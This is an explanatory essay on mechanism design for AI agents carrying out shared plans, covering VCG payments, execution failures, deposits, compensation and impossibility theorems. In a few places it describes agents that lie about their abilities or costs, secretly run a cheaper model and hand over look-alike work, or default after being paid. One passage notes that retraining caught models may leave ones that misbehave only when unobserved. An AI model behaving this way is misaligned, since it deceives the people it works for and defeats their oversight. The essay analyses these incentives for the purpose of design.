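# Mechanism design for AI agents with shared plans: from truthful reports to executed commitments

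## What a truthful report leaves open

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that develops rules for making joint decisions when participants hold private information and will use it to their own advantage. Auctions, elections and public building projects are the usual examples. In the 2007 textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan remarks that the field has an engineering outlook rare in economics, because its practitioners design institutions much as computer scientists design algorithms. Their main tool is money. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that, without payments and with three or more possible outcomes, the only rules nobody can manipulate are those that let one participant dictate the result. Payments allow a designer to ensure that no participant gains by lying about what it wants or what its work costs.

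The guarantee of truthfulness covers only what participants report. That is enough for the sale of a painting, because the auctioneer completes the sale by handing the painting over. But when the participants have to carry out the chosen plan themselves, one of them can report its costs honestly, take its payment, and then not do its part.

AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight, meet this problem as soon as they work for one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) predicts millions of specialised agents inside firms, supply chains and public services, and argues that an agent whose objective exceeds its own abilities and resources must hand parts of it to others. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes the trade that would result: one program hires another on an open market, and the two have separate economic identities and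 possibly conflicting aims. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system on which most current AI agents run.)

### Whose interests the agents serve

Game theorists call such agents self-interested. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) explains that a self-interested agent need not be malicious or even selfish. It has its own description of which states of the world it likes, possibly including good things happening to others, and it acts to bring those states about. For an AI agent that acts for an owner, the description is supposed to come from the owner. A haulage company's planning agent ranks plans by how much they benefit the company. When it deals with another company's agent, it may have reason to inflate its costs or claim actions it cannot perform. *Of Mechanism Design and Multiagent Planning* (van der Krogt, de Weerdt and Zhang) treats planning as a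 mechanism-design problem because of this incentive to misreport.

An AI agent does not take on its owner's preferences exactly, though. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares instructing an agent to writing a contract. Nobody can specify every preference in advance, so the agent's choices drift away from what the owner wanted. The paper adds that researchers still dispute whether language models have stable preferences. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) discusses two readings of "AI preferences", one of which treats the term as shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable enough, an analyst can treat them as though the system were maximising some quantity, whatever happens inside it. Mechanism design needs only this weaker reading, but it does need it, because an agent whose choices follow no stable pattern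 will not respond predictably to payments.

### Reports, plans and payments

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns agents' reports, and sometimes their later actions, into a plan and payments. The *centre* is the party that runs the mechanism, chooses the plan, and makes or collects the payments. An agent's *type* is its private information. In the simplest models, the type is one number, such as a cost. Bergemann and colleagues, who have AI agents in mind, use a much broader type that includes the actions the agent can perform, its preferences over results, its beliefs about the world, and how good its information will be when it acts.

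A *joint plan* is a set of actions assigned to different agents, some of which depend on others being complete. To make one, the centre asks each agent which actions it can perform, and the cost and conditions of each. It also asks which goals the agent has and how much each is worth to it. The value of a plan is the total reward of the goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions.

A mechanism is *truthful in dominant strategies* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. It is *truthful in ex-post Nash equilibrium*, a weaker guarantee, if no agent can gain by misreporting as long as the others are truthful. Under the weaker guarantee, an agent still does not need to know the others' costs or abilities, but it must trust them to report honestly, because one agent's misreport can make it worthwhile for another to misreport.

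Agents also need a reason to join. *Individual rationality* means that a truthful agent does not expect to lose by taking part. The ordinary version assumes that everyone else behaves as the mechanism intends, while *strong individual rationality* keeps the guarantee even when others lie or fail.

The best-known mechanism with dominant-strategy truthfulness is the *VCG mechanism*, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. The centre picks the plan with the highest reported total value. It then charges each agent for its effect on the others, calculated as the best total they could have reached without that agent minus the total they get under the chosen plan. If the agent's presence helps the others, the charge is negative and the agent receives money. The simplest case is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, because that is the value the runner-up loses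 when the top bidder wins.

Under VCG, an agent cannot gain by reporting falsely. Its payoff is its own value for the plan minus its VCG charge. This payoff equals the plan's total value to everybody minus an amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. The agent cannot influence that amount, so it can gain only by raising the total. But if the agent reports truthfully, the centre already chooses the plan with the highest total, so a false report cannot raise it. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the chosen plan is carried out.

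### Two agents and one broken plan

*Creating incentives to prevent execution failures* (Zhang and de Weerdt, 2009) drops that assumption. It studies agents that may misreport their information or refuse to carry out an agreed outcome, and its opening example has only two agents.

Agent 1 has a goal worth 10 to it. Reaching the goal takes two actions in a fixed order. Agent 1 can perform only the first, at a cost of 8. Agent 2 has no goal of its own but can perform the second action at a cost of 1. If both act, the plan is worth 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, so the centre selects it.

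Without agent 1 there would be nothing to do, and agent 2 would have 0. Under the plan agent 2 bears a cost of 1, so agent 1 pays 0 − (−1) = 1. Without agent 2 the goal could not be reached, and agent 1 would have 0. Under the plan agent 1 has 10 − 8 = 2, so agent 2's charge is 0 − 2 = −2, which means it receives 2. Agent 2 has no reason to misreport its cost, because any report below 2 leads to the same plan and payment, and any report above 2 cancels the plan, so agent 2 loses its profit.

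Now suppose that the centre settles all payments in advance.

| | Both agents act | Agent 2 takes its payment and stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 | −8 − 1 = −9 |
| Agent 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Centre | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Total | 1 | −8 |

Agent 2 earns 1 by acting and 2 by not acting. Agent 1, which told the truth and did its work, loses 9. Zhang and de Weerdt also give a general version, in which the first action costs β and the goal is worth β + 2. The payments stay at 1 and 2 for any β, but agent 1 loses β + 1. So the VCG mechanism is not strongly individually rational, and there is no limit to how much a truthful agent can lose.

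Moving the payment date does not fix this by itself. If the centre settles payments after the work, agent 1 already has its goal and can leave without paying the 1 it owes. The centre can make the amounts depend on what each agent actually did, and the theorems on agents that can refuse to act start from payments of this kind.

Whether agent 2 lied depends partly on how its type is defined. In a shorter companion paper, *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, Zhang and de Weerdt count an agent's intention to act as part of its type, so an agent that declares an action and then refuses to perform it has misreported. Bergemann and colleagues treat reporting and acting separately, and require both honesty and *obedience*, which means carrying out the action that the mechanism assigned. This separation makes it easier to see a *double deviation*, in which an agent misreports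 its type and then disobeys its assignment.

Changing one number in the example shows why this combination needs separate attention. Suppose agent 2's true cost is 5 instead of 1. If it reports honestly, the plan is not worth doing and agent 2 gets 0. If it reports a cost of 1 and then does the work, it receives 2, spends 5 and loses 3, so the VCG mechanism deters the lie as intended. But if it reports 1 and then does nothing, it keeps the 2. A proof that lying doesn't benefit agents that always act therefore doesn't cover an agent that can lie and then not act.

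### What one agent owes another

Agent 1 did its part because it was counting on agent 2. A *commitment* makes that reliance explicit. It is an obligation of one agent to another to bring about a stated result once a stated condition holds. In the usual notation, C(d, c, p, q), the debtor d owes the creditor c the result q if the condition p is met. In the example, agent 2 is the debtor, agent 1 is the creditor, p is the completion of the first action, and q is the completion of the second. Agent 1 spent 8 to satisfy the condition, but the second action was never completed. The VCG payments do not penalize agent 2 for this. Because agent 2 has already been paid, its declaration is close to *cheap talk*, an announcement that costs nothing and binds no one. How often language models break such announcements is a question for experiments.

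*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for pairs of language-model agents that cooperate in the video game Minecraft. One agent sees an order for a crafting table, and its partner sees which of them is assigned to craft it. If the partner is assigned, the protocol sets up two linked commitments. The first agent commits unconditionally to deliver planks to the partner, and the partner commits to give the first agent the finished table if the planks have arrived. Verified receipt of the planks discharges the first commitment and triggers the second. The software logs the receipt when it occurs, so evidence of the delivery remains after the partner has used up the planks.

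Zhu and colleagues also check separately whether the agents formed a commitment, whether they fulfilled it, and whether fulfilling it accomplished the original task. Two agents may keep every promise and still fail at the task because the wrong one did the crafting. A *non-delivery penalty*, a charge on an agent whose committed part was not executed, does not correct a commitment that was wrong from the start.

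### Cannot, will not, tried and failed

An agent may fail to do its part because it claimed an ability it lacked and the centre built a plan on the claim. Zhang and de Weerdt call this over-reporting, because it makes infeasible plans look feasible. With payment in advance, an agent with no ability at all collects the same 2 as agent 2 did, and agent 1 loses the same 9. Concealing an ability is a smaller problem for the VCG mechanism, because it amounts to declaring an infinite cost for the action, and the ordinary truthfulness argument already covers false costs.

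An agent may also be able to do its part but refuse, because it would now lose more than it gains by acting. It can also refuse partially, by running a cheaper model than the job called for and handing over something that resembles its part. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* considers a setting where the buyer sees the final output but not how the agent produced it. In that setting, the usual pricing by quantity of text processed gives the agent too little reason to put in effort that the buyer cannot observe.

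An agent may also try and fail, because a website is down or a delivery goes astray. Its *success probability* is the chance that it completes its part if it tries. Zhang and de Weerdt class failure despite trying as *accidental failure* and put both inability and refusal under *deliberate failure*. "Deliberate" doesn't quite fit a language model that sincerely overrated itself, but the category does separate out the failures that an honest and accurate declaration would have prevented.

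The centre usually sees only that the work is missing. Zhang and de Weerdt concede that the centre cannot tell a deliberate failure from an accidental one, and they leave open how to handle both together. This is a problem for any penalty scheme, because a penalty large enough to deter refusal will also fall on agents that were unlucky.

All of this would matter less if each part of a plan had value on its own. An agent that skips one of ten unrelated errands loses only that errand's value. But a joint plan often produces value only at the end. Agent 1's action, for example, costs 8 and is worth nothing until agent 2 has acted. A plan is also more likely to fail when it needs more agents. If ten agents each complete their part with probability 0.95, independently of one another, and the plan needs all ten, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The order of the actions also determines who bears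 the loss, since agents that act early spend their money before they learn whether the others will follow.

When execution stops partway through a plan, it also hides information about the agents that come later. In one of Zhang and de Weerdt's cases, three agents act in sequence, and the second and third have both claimed actions they do not have. Execution stops at the second agent, and the centre detects its false claim. The third agent never gets its turn, so its false claim goes undetected.

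### Three kinds of evidence

Theorems, experiments with language-model agents, and records of markets that already charge for non-delivery have different strengths and weaknesses. A theorem covers every agent that fits its assumptions, including agents nobody has built yet, and it can establish that no mechanism of a certain kind exists, which no experiment could. Its weakness is its assumptions, and Bergemann and colleagues call their own applications deliberately stylized. Experiments test whether actual models behave as the assumptions require, though Hadfield and Koh warn that the evidence on AI behaviour is thin and that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Market records show what happens over years with real money at stake, but the participants are mostly companies, and there is seldom a comparable market without the penalty.

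## Theorems on agents that can refuse to act

The *revelation principle* lets theorists make claims about every possible mechanism without examining each one. For any equilibrium under any set of rules, even if participants lie wherever lying pays, some *direct mechanism* gives the same results with everyone telling the truth. In a direct mechanism, each participant only reports its type. Theorists can therefore find the best result any mechanism could achieve by searching only the truthful direct ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the principle to Gibbard in 1973 and credits Roger Myerson with the most general one. It adds that direct mechanisms do not describe real institutions but are easier to analyse, and that a researcher who has found the best one can translate it back into more realistic rules.

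Early versions of the revelation principle dealt with participants that only report. One uninformed party then makes all the decisions, and messages need to travel only from the agents to that party, as *Private disclosures* explains. Agents that act also need to receive instructions, and Myerson extended the principle to them in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). In his model, as *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, agents hold private information and take private actions, and the principal, who designs the mechanism, can observe neither.

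### Honesty and obedience together

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) explains the result with an imaginary mediator whom everybody trusts. Each agent reports its type to the mediator in confidence, and the mediator then privately recommends an action to each agent. Economists call the problem of getting honest reports adverse selection, and the problem of getting agents to follow the recommendations moral hazard. The mediator's plan is *incentive compatible* if honesty and obedience together are an equilibrium. The theorem is that every equilibrium of every institution is equivalent to some incentive-compatible plan.

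The proof works by simulation. Suppose that in an equilibrium of some existing market, agents exaggerate their costs and then skip part of the work. A mediator instead asks the agents for their true costs, computes the exaggerated reports they would have sent, and runs those reports through the old market's rules. It then recommends that each agent do only the part of its assigned work that it would have done in the old market. If an agent could gain by lying to this mediator or ignoring its advice, it could also have gained in the old market by departing from its own strategy, which the equilibrium rules out.

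Obedience in this sense is a modest achievement, because the mediator never recommends more than the agents would have done anyway. The principle implies that if honesty and obedience cannot support a plan, no other institution can, which is why Myerson's framework is so useful for proving impossibility results. It does not guarantee that a good plan exists.

Whether agents report truthfully can also depend on the mediator keeping reports secret. In an example from Myerson, a seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 100 or 20, each with even odds. Under one incentive-compatible plan, a seller who values the object at 0 expects 33.33 whether they report honestly or claim 80, so they gain nothing by lying. But if the seller first learns that the buyer's value is 100, they expect 50 from honesty and five-sixths of 80, about 66.67, from lying. A mechanism that posted AI agents'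 reports to a shared log could fail in the same way. Truthfulness in dominant strategies or in ex-post equilibrium does not depend on this secrecy, which is a reason to want it for agents that may read one another's messages.

There may also be more than one mediator. Myerson (1982) introduced a model in which several principals each coordinate their own agents. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) shows that several versions of the revelation principle hold in this model.

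### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

Bergemann and colleagues rebuild the principle for an AI agent when the designer knows neither what the agent wants nor what it can do. Events in their single-agent model run in this order:

1. Chance fixes the state of the world, θ, and the agent's type, t. The agent learns t.
2. The agent reports a type t′, which must be one that it can pass itself off as. (It can hide an ability but cannot fake one.)
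3. The mechanism replies with a contingent plan, a, which names an action for each signal the agent might receive later.
4. The agent privately receives a signal, s, about the state, and acts.
5. The agent gets its own payoff, u, plus a reward, r, which may depend on its report, its action and the state.

A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition, so the same notation covers training rewards and permissions. The "report" can be a score on a test before deployment, a proposed action awaiting approval, an interview, or a record of behaviour during a trial period. A model can misreport without consciously lying. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be the ones that misbehave only when nobody is checking, even if none of them understands the situation.

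For the agent to be honest and obedient, the following has to hold for every type t, every type t′ it could claim, and every rule d that turns the recommended plan and the signal into an action the agent can perform:

E[u(a(s), θ) + r(t, a(s), θ)] ≥ E[u(d(a, s), θ) + r(t′, d(a, s), θ)]

E is the agent's expected value. On the left, the agent reports truthfully and follows the plan it gets. On the right, it reports t′, gets the plan meant for t′, and does whatever benefits it most. If t′ equals t, the inequality tests only obedience, and if d follows the plan, it tests only honesty. An agent can pass both tests and still fail the full inequality, as agent 2 does in the earlier double deviation, where its true cost is 5. If it reports honestly, it has no assignment to disobey. It gains nothing by lying and then doing the work, but it does gain by lying and then doing nothing.

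With this constraint in place, Bergemann and colleagues prove that an honest and obedient direct mechanism can achieve anything that a mechanism with arbitrary messages can achieve in equilibrium. They then give two conditions, one nested in the other, that determine which behaviour some reward schedule can support when rewards depend on the report and the action but not on the state.

The inner condition concerns obedience within a single report. Suppose only the agent can see whether a job is easy or hard. Careful work costs it 2 on an easy job and 6 on a hard one, while quick work costs 1 on an easy job and 2 on a hard one. Its owner wants careful work on hard jobs and quick work on easy ones. The agent will work carefully on a hard job only if the bonus for careful work is at least 4, and quickly on an easy job only if that bonus is at most 1, so no bonus works. Any bonus between 1 and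 4 supports the opposite policy, careful work on easy jobs and quick work on hard ones, but that policy is no use to the owner.

In general, write U(a, s) for the agent's own expected payoff from action a after signal s, before any reward, and a(s) for the action the policy assigns. For every loop of signals s₁, s₂, …, back to s₁, the policy must satisfy

Σₖ [U(a(sₖ), sₖ) − U(a(sₖ₊₁), sₖ)] ≥ 0. (O)

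Each term compares the assigned action with the one assigned to the next signal in the loop. Rewards do not appear because each action's reward would be added once and subtracted once. In the example, the sum is (−1 + 2) + (−6 + 2) = −3, so the owner's policy fails.

The outer condition concerns truth across reports. Take reward schedules that satisfy the inner condition, and let G(t, t′) be what type t expects from the schedule designed for type t′ if it chooses its best available action after each signal. For every loop of types in which each type can pass itself off as the next,

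Σₖ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0. (T)

The words "best available action" allow for double deviations, because the condition does not assume that an agent that lies about its type then acts like the type it imitates. A policy is achievable if and only if (O) holds for every type and there are supporting schedules that satisfy (T). If the agent learns nothing between reporting and acting, and any type can claim to be any other, (O) no longer applies and (T) reduces to a condition that Rochet published in 1987. With a finite set of types, a computer can quickly check whether a given policy is achievable, but finding the best policy is harder.

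The paper is preliminary, and some of its assumptions suit a developer training its own model better than a market of agents with different owners. The theorem requires the target behaviour to be an equilibrium but allows others, so it does not rule out collusion. The paper's examples with several agents also use free and unlimited rewards, which a developer can provide in training by increasing a number. But an agent working for a haulage company responds to money in the company's account, which somebody has to supply.

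### Paying for what happened

Joint plans complicate VCG payments because agent 1's value for the plan depends on whether agent 2 told the truth. Before payments, the plan is worth 2 to agent 1 if agent 2 acts and −8 if it does not. Economists call such valuations interdependent. Ghoneim and Rintanen, in *Reassignment-Based Strategy-Proof Mechanism for Interdependent Task Allocation*, describe a general remedy that Mezzetti introduced in 2004. Agents first report their types, and the centre picks a plan. Once the result is known, they report what it was worth to them, and the centre uses these second reports to compute payments of the VCG family. Truthful reporting is then an ex-post equilibrium. An agent's second report affects only what the others pay, so the agent has no reason to falsify it, but also no reason to take care over it.

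Zhang and de Weerdt use the same stages but replace the second report with monitoring. Agents declare their types, the centre chooses a plan, and the agents execute as much of it as they are able and willing to. Each agent then makes an outcome-contingent payment, which depends on what was executed. If both agents in the example act, the result is the same as under ordinary VCG, and each earns 1.

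If agent 2 defaults, agent 1 has spent 8 and reached no goal. Agent 1 would have had 0 without agent 2 and now has −8, so agent 2 owes 0 − (−8) = 8. Agent 2 has neither gained nor lost anything before payments, so agent 1 owes 0. Agent 2 therefore ends with −8, whereas working would have brought it 1, so the double deviation is no longer profitable either. However, agent 1 also ends with −8, even though it was honest.

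This happens because VCG ties each agent's payoff to the total value for all agents. When the centre computes payments from the executed outcome, that total is the value the agents actually achieved, so if it collapses, every agent's payoff falls with it. In the example, the wasted resources are worth 8, the two agents lose 16 between them, and the centre keeps the other 8.

### Compensation, and who pays for it

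Zhang and de Weerdt's mechanism keeps these payments when everything goes to plan and changes them when the centre detects a failure. The failing agent must then pay at least the largest gain that any type it could have declared would get from the unfinished result. Every other agent pays its own declared gain from the unfinished result. An agent that has only incurred costs therefore gets them back, possibly with something added. Agent 1 receives 8 and ends at 0.

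Since agent 2 has no goal of its own, the unfinished plan is worth 0 to it. If its possible types differ only in cost, the minimum charge is therefore 0. This charge is enough to deter agent 2 from defaulting, because it earns 1 by working and nothing by defaulting. But the centre must then pay agent 1's 8 itself. If the centre instead charges agent 2 the same 8 as before and passes it on to agent 1, the centre's budget balances. The table gives each party's result when agent 2 defaults.

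| | VCG paid in advance | VCG on the executed outcome | Compensation, with a charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −9 | −8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | −8 | −8 |
| Centre | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The last column assumes that agent 2 has 8 and will hand it over after abandoning its part of the plan. Van der Krogt and colleagues had already proposed collecting a deposit before planning starts. They set it at the total value of the declared goals, 10 in this case, and return it only to agents whose own part succeeds. In their longer paper, Zhang and de Weerdt combine this deposit with compensation and have the VCG payments made in advance. Agent 1 has then paid 1 and spent 8, so it needs 9 to recover its losses. The centre has taken in 1, paid out 2 and kept a deposit of 10, so it has exactly 9 left.

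The deposit can be very large compared with what agent 2 stands to earn. In the version where agent 1's action costs β and its goal is worth β + 2, fully compensating agent 1 takes β + 1, and the centre needs a deposit of β + 2 to cover it. If β is 998, agent 2 has to lock up 1,000 for the chance to earn 1. A deposit of slightly more than 1 would deter it from defaulting, and the other 999 or so only protects agent 1. If limited liability caps what agent 2 can be made to pay, the centre must make up the difference or agent 1 must bear the risk. Zhang and de Weerdt acknowledge that a centre with a limited budget may be unable to compensate everyone.

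When the penalties are large enough, honesty is an ex-post Nash equilibrium. The argument relies on a fact about VCG that van der Krogt and colleagues proved first: when the others are truthful, an agent can gain by claiming an ability it lacks only if the resulting plan breaks down. If the plan can be executed, the centre could have chosen a plan at least as good under an honest report. So an agent that wants to profit from a false claim or a refusal has to cause a visible failure, and because everybody else is honest, the centre knows whom to charge. Any other lie leaves the plan executable, and the ordinary VCG argument shows that it brings no gain.

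That reasoning assumes a centre that always finds the best plan, but optimal planning is intractable in general, as van der Krogt and colleagues point out. If the planner makes mistakes, an agent may gain by misreporting to steer it towards a better plan. Agents still have no reason to misreport if the planner always picks the best option from a set of plans fixed beforehand. In their example, a block-stacking puzzle, the planner considers only plans that first put every misplaced block on the table. This guarantee does not extend to a language model that improvises plans.

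The equilibrium also assumes that the other agents are honest, but an agent receives compensation only when another agent was dishonest. If agent 1 suspects that agent 2 will default, it can declare a cost of 8.9 instead of its true cost of 8. The plan still appears to be worth 10 − 8.9 − 1 = 0.1, so the centre still selects it. If agent 2 defaults, agent 1 receives its declared 8.9 and makes a profit of 0.9 even though the project failed. If agent 2 does its part, agent 1 pays the usual 1 and is no worse off than if it had told the truth.

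The lie is risky only if agent 1 is unsure of agent 2's cost. If that cost were 1.5, an honest report would produce a plan worth 0.5, and a report of 8.9 would cancel the plan. But if agent 1 knows that the cost is 1, any suspicion of a default makes 8.9 the better report. Compensation protects an honest agent from other agents' failures, but an agent that expects such failures can still gain more by lying.

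### Why no other payment rule fixes this

Replacing the compensation formula, which pays agent 1 according to its own declaration, would not solve the problem. Zhang and de Weerdt's impossibility theorem shows that if agents can deliberately fail, no efficient mechanism (one that always selects the plan with the highest declared value) is truthful in dominant strategies. This holds even if the centre pays after execution and detects every failure, and even if the designer does not require the mechanism to protect participants and the centre from losses.

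The two-agent example shows why. Suppose agent 2 declares a cost of 1 but intends to default, and agent 1 has one of two types. Type A has a goal worth 10 and a cost of 8, as before. Type B has a goal worth 4 and a cost of 5. An efficient centre orders the plan for type A, where it appears to be worth 1, and does nothing for type B, where it would be worth −2. Let x be what agent 1 receives if it reports A, does its work and sees the plan fail, and let y be what it receives if it reports B and nothing happens.

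- Type A is honest only if x − 8 ≥ y, so x must be at least y + 8.
- Type B is honest only if y ≥ x − 5, so x can be at most y + 5.

No payments satisfy both. Detecting agent 2's failure does not help, because a type B agent that claims to be type A performs the first action exactly as a real type A would. The loop from A to B and back also fails Rochet's condition, with a sum of −8 + 5 = −3. The efficient plan has type A act because its goal is valuable. But after a default nobody reaches the goal, so only the cost matters, and type B's cost is lower. Any compensation large enough for type A therefore gives type B a reason to claim to be type A.

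Zhang and de Weerdt's shorter paper, which states the theorem, omits the formal proofs for lack of space. Their longer paper proves a narrower result about their own mechanism with deposits. The proof uses three agents, two of which have claimed actions that do not exist, and two possible plans. For one set of true values, honesty requires the compensation after the first plan fails to be at least as large as the compensation after the second fails. For another set, the compensation after the second fails must be larger by at least 1.

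The 2008 paper by van der Krogt and colleagues concludes that VCG with deposits is truthful, but its proof establishes only ex-post truthfulness, so it neither supplies the missing proof nor contradicts the theorem. The proof lets one agent lie while everyone else's declarations are true. That would be enough to show dominant-strategy truthfulness in an ordinary auction, where a bidder's value for a painting does not depend on whether the other bidders lied, but the value of a joint plan does depend on whether the other agents lied.

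Ghoneim and Rintanen do give a proof, for a related problem in which a centre hires agents to perform tasks in a set order and each completed task has a value of its own. One of their examples is a land-improvement project with seven tasks in sequence. Contractor i can do the third task for 6, but contractor j falsely claims that it can do it for 5. If i is honest, j wins the task and fails, and the project stops before i reaches the profitable fifth task. So if the centre pays only for completed work, i does better to claim a cost of 4, win the third task and keep the project going. If the centre pays for uncompleted work as well, i may prefer to let j take the first task so that the project fails at once. To remove both incentives, the centre would have to base the payment on i's true cost for work it never did, which i can misreport.

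There are two known ways around the theorem, and both need strong assumptions about the setting. Zhang and de Weerdt show that their compensation mechanism becomes truthful in dominant strategies under *full verification*, where the centre learns every agent's true type during execution. In a scheduling problem whose only private information is how long each job takes, the centre can do this by timing the jobs. In the two-agent example, it would have to learn agent 1's real cost and the value of a goal that nobody reached.

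Ghoneim and Rintanen instead reassign a failed task to the agent with the next-lowest reported cost and continue. An agent that caused a failure gets no pay, even for tasks it completed. They prove that these rules restore dominant-strategy truthfulness without exposing honest agents or the centre to losses. But they assume the centre assigns a task only if the task's own value covers its cost. This excludes the two-agent example, where the first action has no value of its own. And if agents have limited resources, so that taking one task rules out another, the centre can lose money again.

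### When the agent did try

In all of these results, detecting a failure means seeing that an action did not happen and knowing which agent was supposed to take it. This does not distinguish refusal from bad luck, a limitation that Zhang and de Weerdt acknowledge.

With a charge of 8 for failure, an honest agent whose attempts sometimes fail can expect to lose by taking part. Suppose agent 2 always tries, spends 1 whether or not it succeeds, and succeeds with probability q. It receives 2 if it succeeds, so its expected gain is 2q − 8(1 − q) − 1 = 10q − 9, which is negative if q is below 0.9. If it succeeds four times in five, it expects to lose 1. The charge itself is reasonable, since 10q − 9 is also the expected value of the whole plan, and the centre should not have started the plan if q was below 0.9. But the centre never asked for q and assumed that an agent able and willing to act would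 succeed.

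## Theorems on agents that may fail by accident

In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) have the centre ask for q. Each agent privately knows its cost of attempting each task, which it bears whether or not it succeeds, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The agents and the centre are *risk-neutral*: they care only about their average profit. Agents succeed or fail independently of one another. The centre pays only after seeing which tasks they completed.

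An agent that cannot do a task at all has a success probability of 0. A single number therefore covers both inability and bad luck, and the centre does not need to find out which caused a failure.

### Paying for success instead of promises

Asking for q gives agents something new to lie about. Suppose attempts cost nothing, and the centre hires the agent that reports the highest success probability and pays it a fixed fee if it succeeds. Every agent will report 1, because that gives it the best chance of earning the fee and it loses nothing if it fails.

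The VCG mechanism has the same weakness. Suppose a task is worth 100 to the centre. Contractor A has a cost of 30 and a success probability of 0.9, so hiring A is worth 90 − 30 = 60 on average. Contractor B has a cost of 10 and a success probability of 0.5, so hiring B is worth 50 − 10 = 40. If both are honest, A wins. VCG pays A the declared expected value of its work minus the net value of hiring B, 90 − 40 = 50, so A makes a profit of 20. But if B claims a success probability of 0.9, hiring B appears to be worth 90 − 10 = 80, and B wins. It receives 90 − 60 = 30 and makes a profit of 20, although it will fail half the time. If it claims to be certain of success, its profit is 30.

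In ordinary VCG, an agent's report affects its payment only by changing the chosen plan. Here the centre's own benefit depends on how reliable the winner is, so the winner's claim about its reliability goes straight into its payment. Porter and colleagues take the claim out of the formula and put the actual result in its place. With V for the value of the task, the winner i receives

V·μ − maxₖ≠ᵢ (q̂ₖV − ĉₖ)

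where μ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the hats mark what the other agents reported. The maximum is the best the centre could have expected from anybody else, or 0 if nobody else was worth hiring. Losers receive nothing. Since μ equals 1 with the winner's true probability qᵢ, the winner's expected profit is

qᵢV − cᵢ − maxₖ≠ᵢ (q̂ₖV − ĉₖ).

The agent's own report does not appear in this expression, so the report affects only whether the agent wins. Winning is profitable if the agent's true qᵢV − cᵢ is higher than the best rival offer, and in that case an honest report wins. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. The table applies the rule to the two contractors.

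| | A wins honestly | B wins by claiming 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on success | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Payment on failure | −40 | −60 |
| Cost of trying | 30 | 10 |
| Expected profit | 54 − 4 − 30 = 20 | 20 − 30 − 10 = −20 |

The rule also gives A a reason to try. If A wins and then does nothing, it pays 40. Trying costs A 30 but raises the payment it expects to receive by 90. Any honest winner likewise gains by trying, because the centre hires an agent only if qV is greater than its cost. An agent also cannot profit from the double deviation of lying to win and then doing nothing, since it gets no reward and may owe a fine.

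### Who carries the risk

An honest A that tries and fails loses 70, which is the fine of 40 plus the 30 it spent. The centre gets 40 either way, because it keeps 100 − 60 if A succeeds and collects the fine if A fails. In effect, A has bought the project for 40 and keeps whatever it yields. The mechanism compensates A for this risk by paying well for success, so A gains 30 with probability 0.9 and loses 70 with probability 0.1.

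The winner's terms get worse when a rival is almost as good. In one of Porter and colleagues' examples, a company outsources a project worth 300. One contractor has a cost of 100 and a success probability of 0.8, and its rival has a cost of 80 and a probability of 0.7. The better contractor receives 170 if it succeeds and pays 130 if it fails. Its expected profit is 10, but it loses 230 if it fails, including its cost. Porter and colleagues write that they do not know how to reduce this risk.

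Without fines, B would again profit from lying. Its claim of 0.9 would earn it 40 half the time, for an expected profit of 10. B profits from the lie whenever limited liability caps its fine below 20. The centre could instead give both contractors a fixed sum on top of the usual payments, 40 for A and 60 for B, whoever wins. Nobody would then pay a fine, and honesty would remain the best strategy, but the centre would expect to pay 150 for work worth 90 on average. Porter and colleagues consider adding fixed sums of this general kind and reject them because the payments become unacceptably high.

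### When one task depends on another

For a single task, the mechanism has four properties that designers usually want:

- Honesty is a dominant strategy.
- An honest agent does not expect to lose by taking part.
- The centre does not expect to lose if the agents are honest.
- The chosen assignment has the highest expected total value.

The same holds for several independent tasks whose values add up, because the centre can treat each task separately. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism for joint plans can have all four properties.

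Part of the difficulty arises even when agents never fail. Suppose two tasks are worth 3 together and nothing apart, and each has only one agent able to do it, at no cost and with certain success. If either agent were absent, the centre would get nothing, so the mechanism pays each agent 3. The centre therefore pays 6 for tasks worth 3 and loses 3. Its loss of 1 in the VCG example with agents 1 and 2 has the same cause. No mechanism with the other three properties can always avoid such losses. If the centre agrees to bear them, the other properties still hold, as long as no task has to wait for another.

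Dependence between tasks creates a separate problem, even if only one task has any value. In Porter and colleagues' proof, task 2 is worth 5 but can start only after task 1, which is worth nothing alone. Agent 1 can do task 1 at a cost of 2 and task 2 at a cost of 1. Agent 2 claims it can do task 1 at a cost of 1, but it cannot do it at all.

If agent 1 is honest, an efficient centre gives task 1 to agent 2, because that appears to save 1. Agent 2 fails, and agent 1 never gets to start. The centre cannot pay agent 1 anything for waiting, because an agent unable to do task 2 could then pretend to be agent 1 and collect the same payment without ever having to work. The centre also cannot pay such an agent to report honestly, because after an honest report there would be no project and no money. So an honest agent 1 gets at most 0.

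Agent 1 can do better by claiming that task 1 costs it nothing and task 2 costs it 4. The efficient plan then gives it both tasks. The centre must pay it at least 4, because an agent that really had those costs would otherwise lose money. Agent 1's true cost is 3, so the lie earns it at least 1. It has the same motive as the contractor in Ghoneim and Rintanen's land-improvement project, who understated a cost to keep a task from going to someone unreliable.

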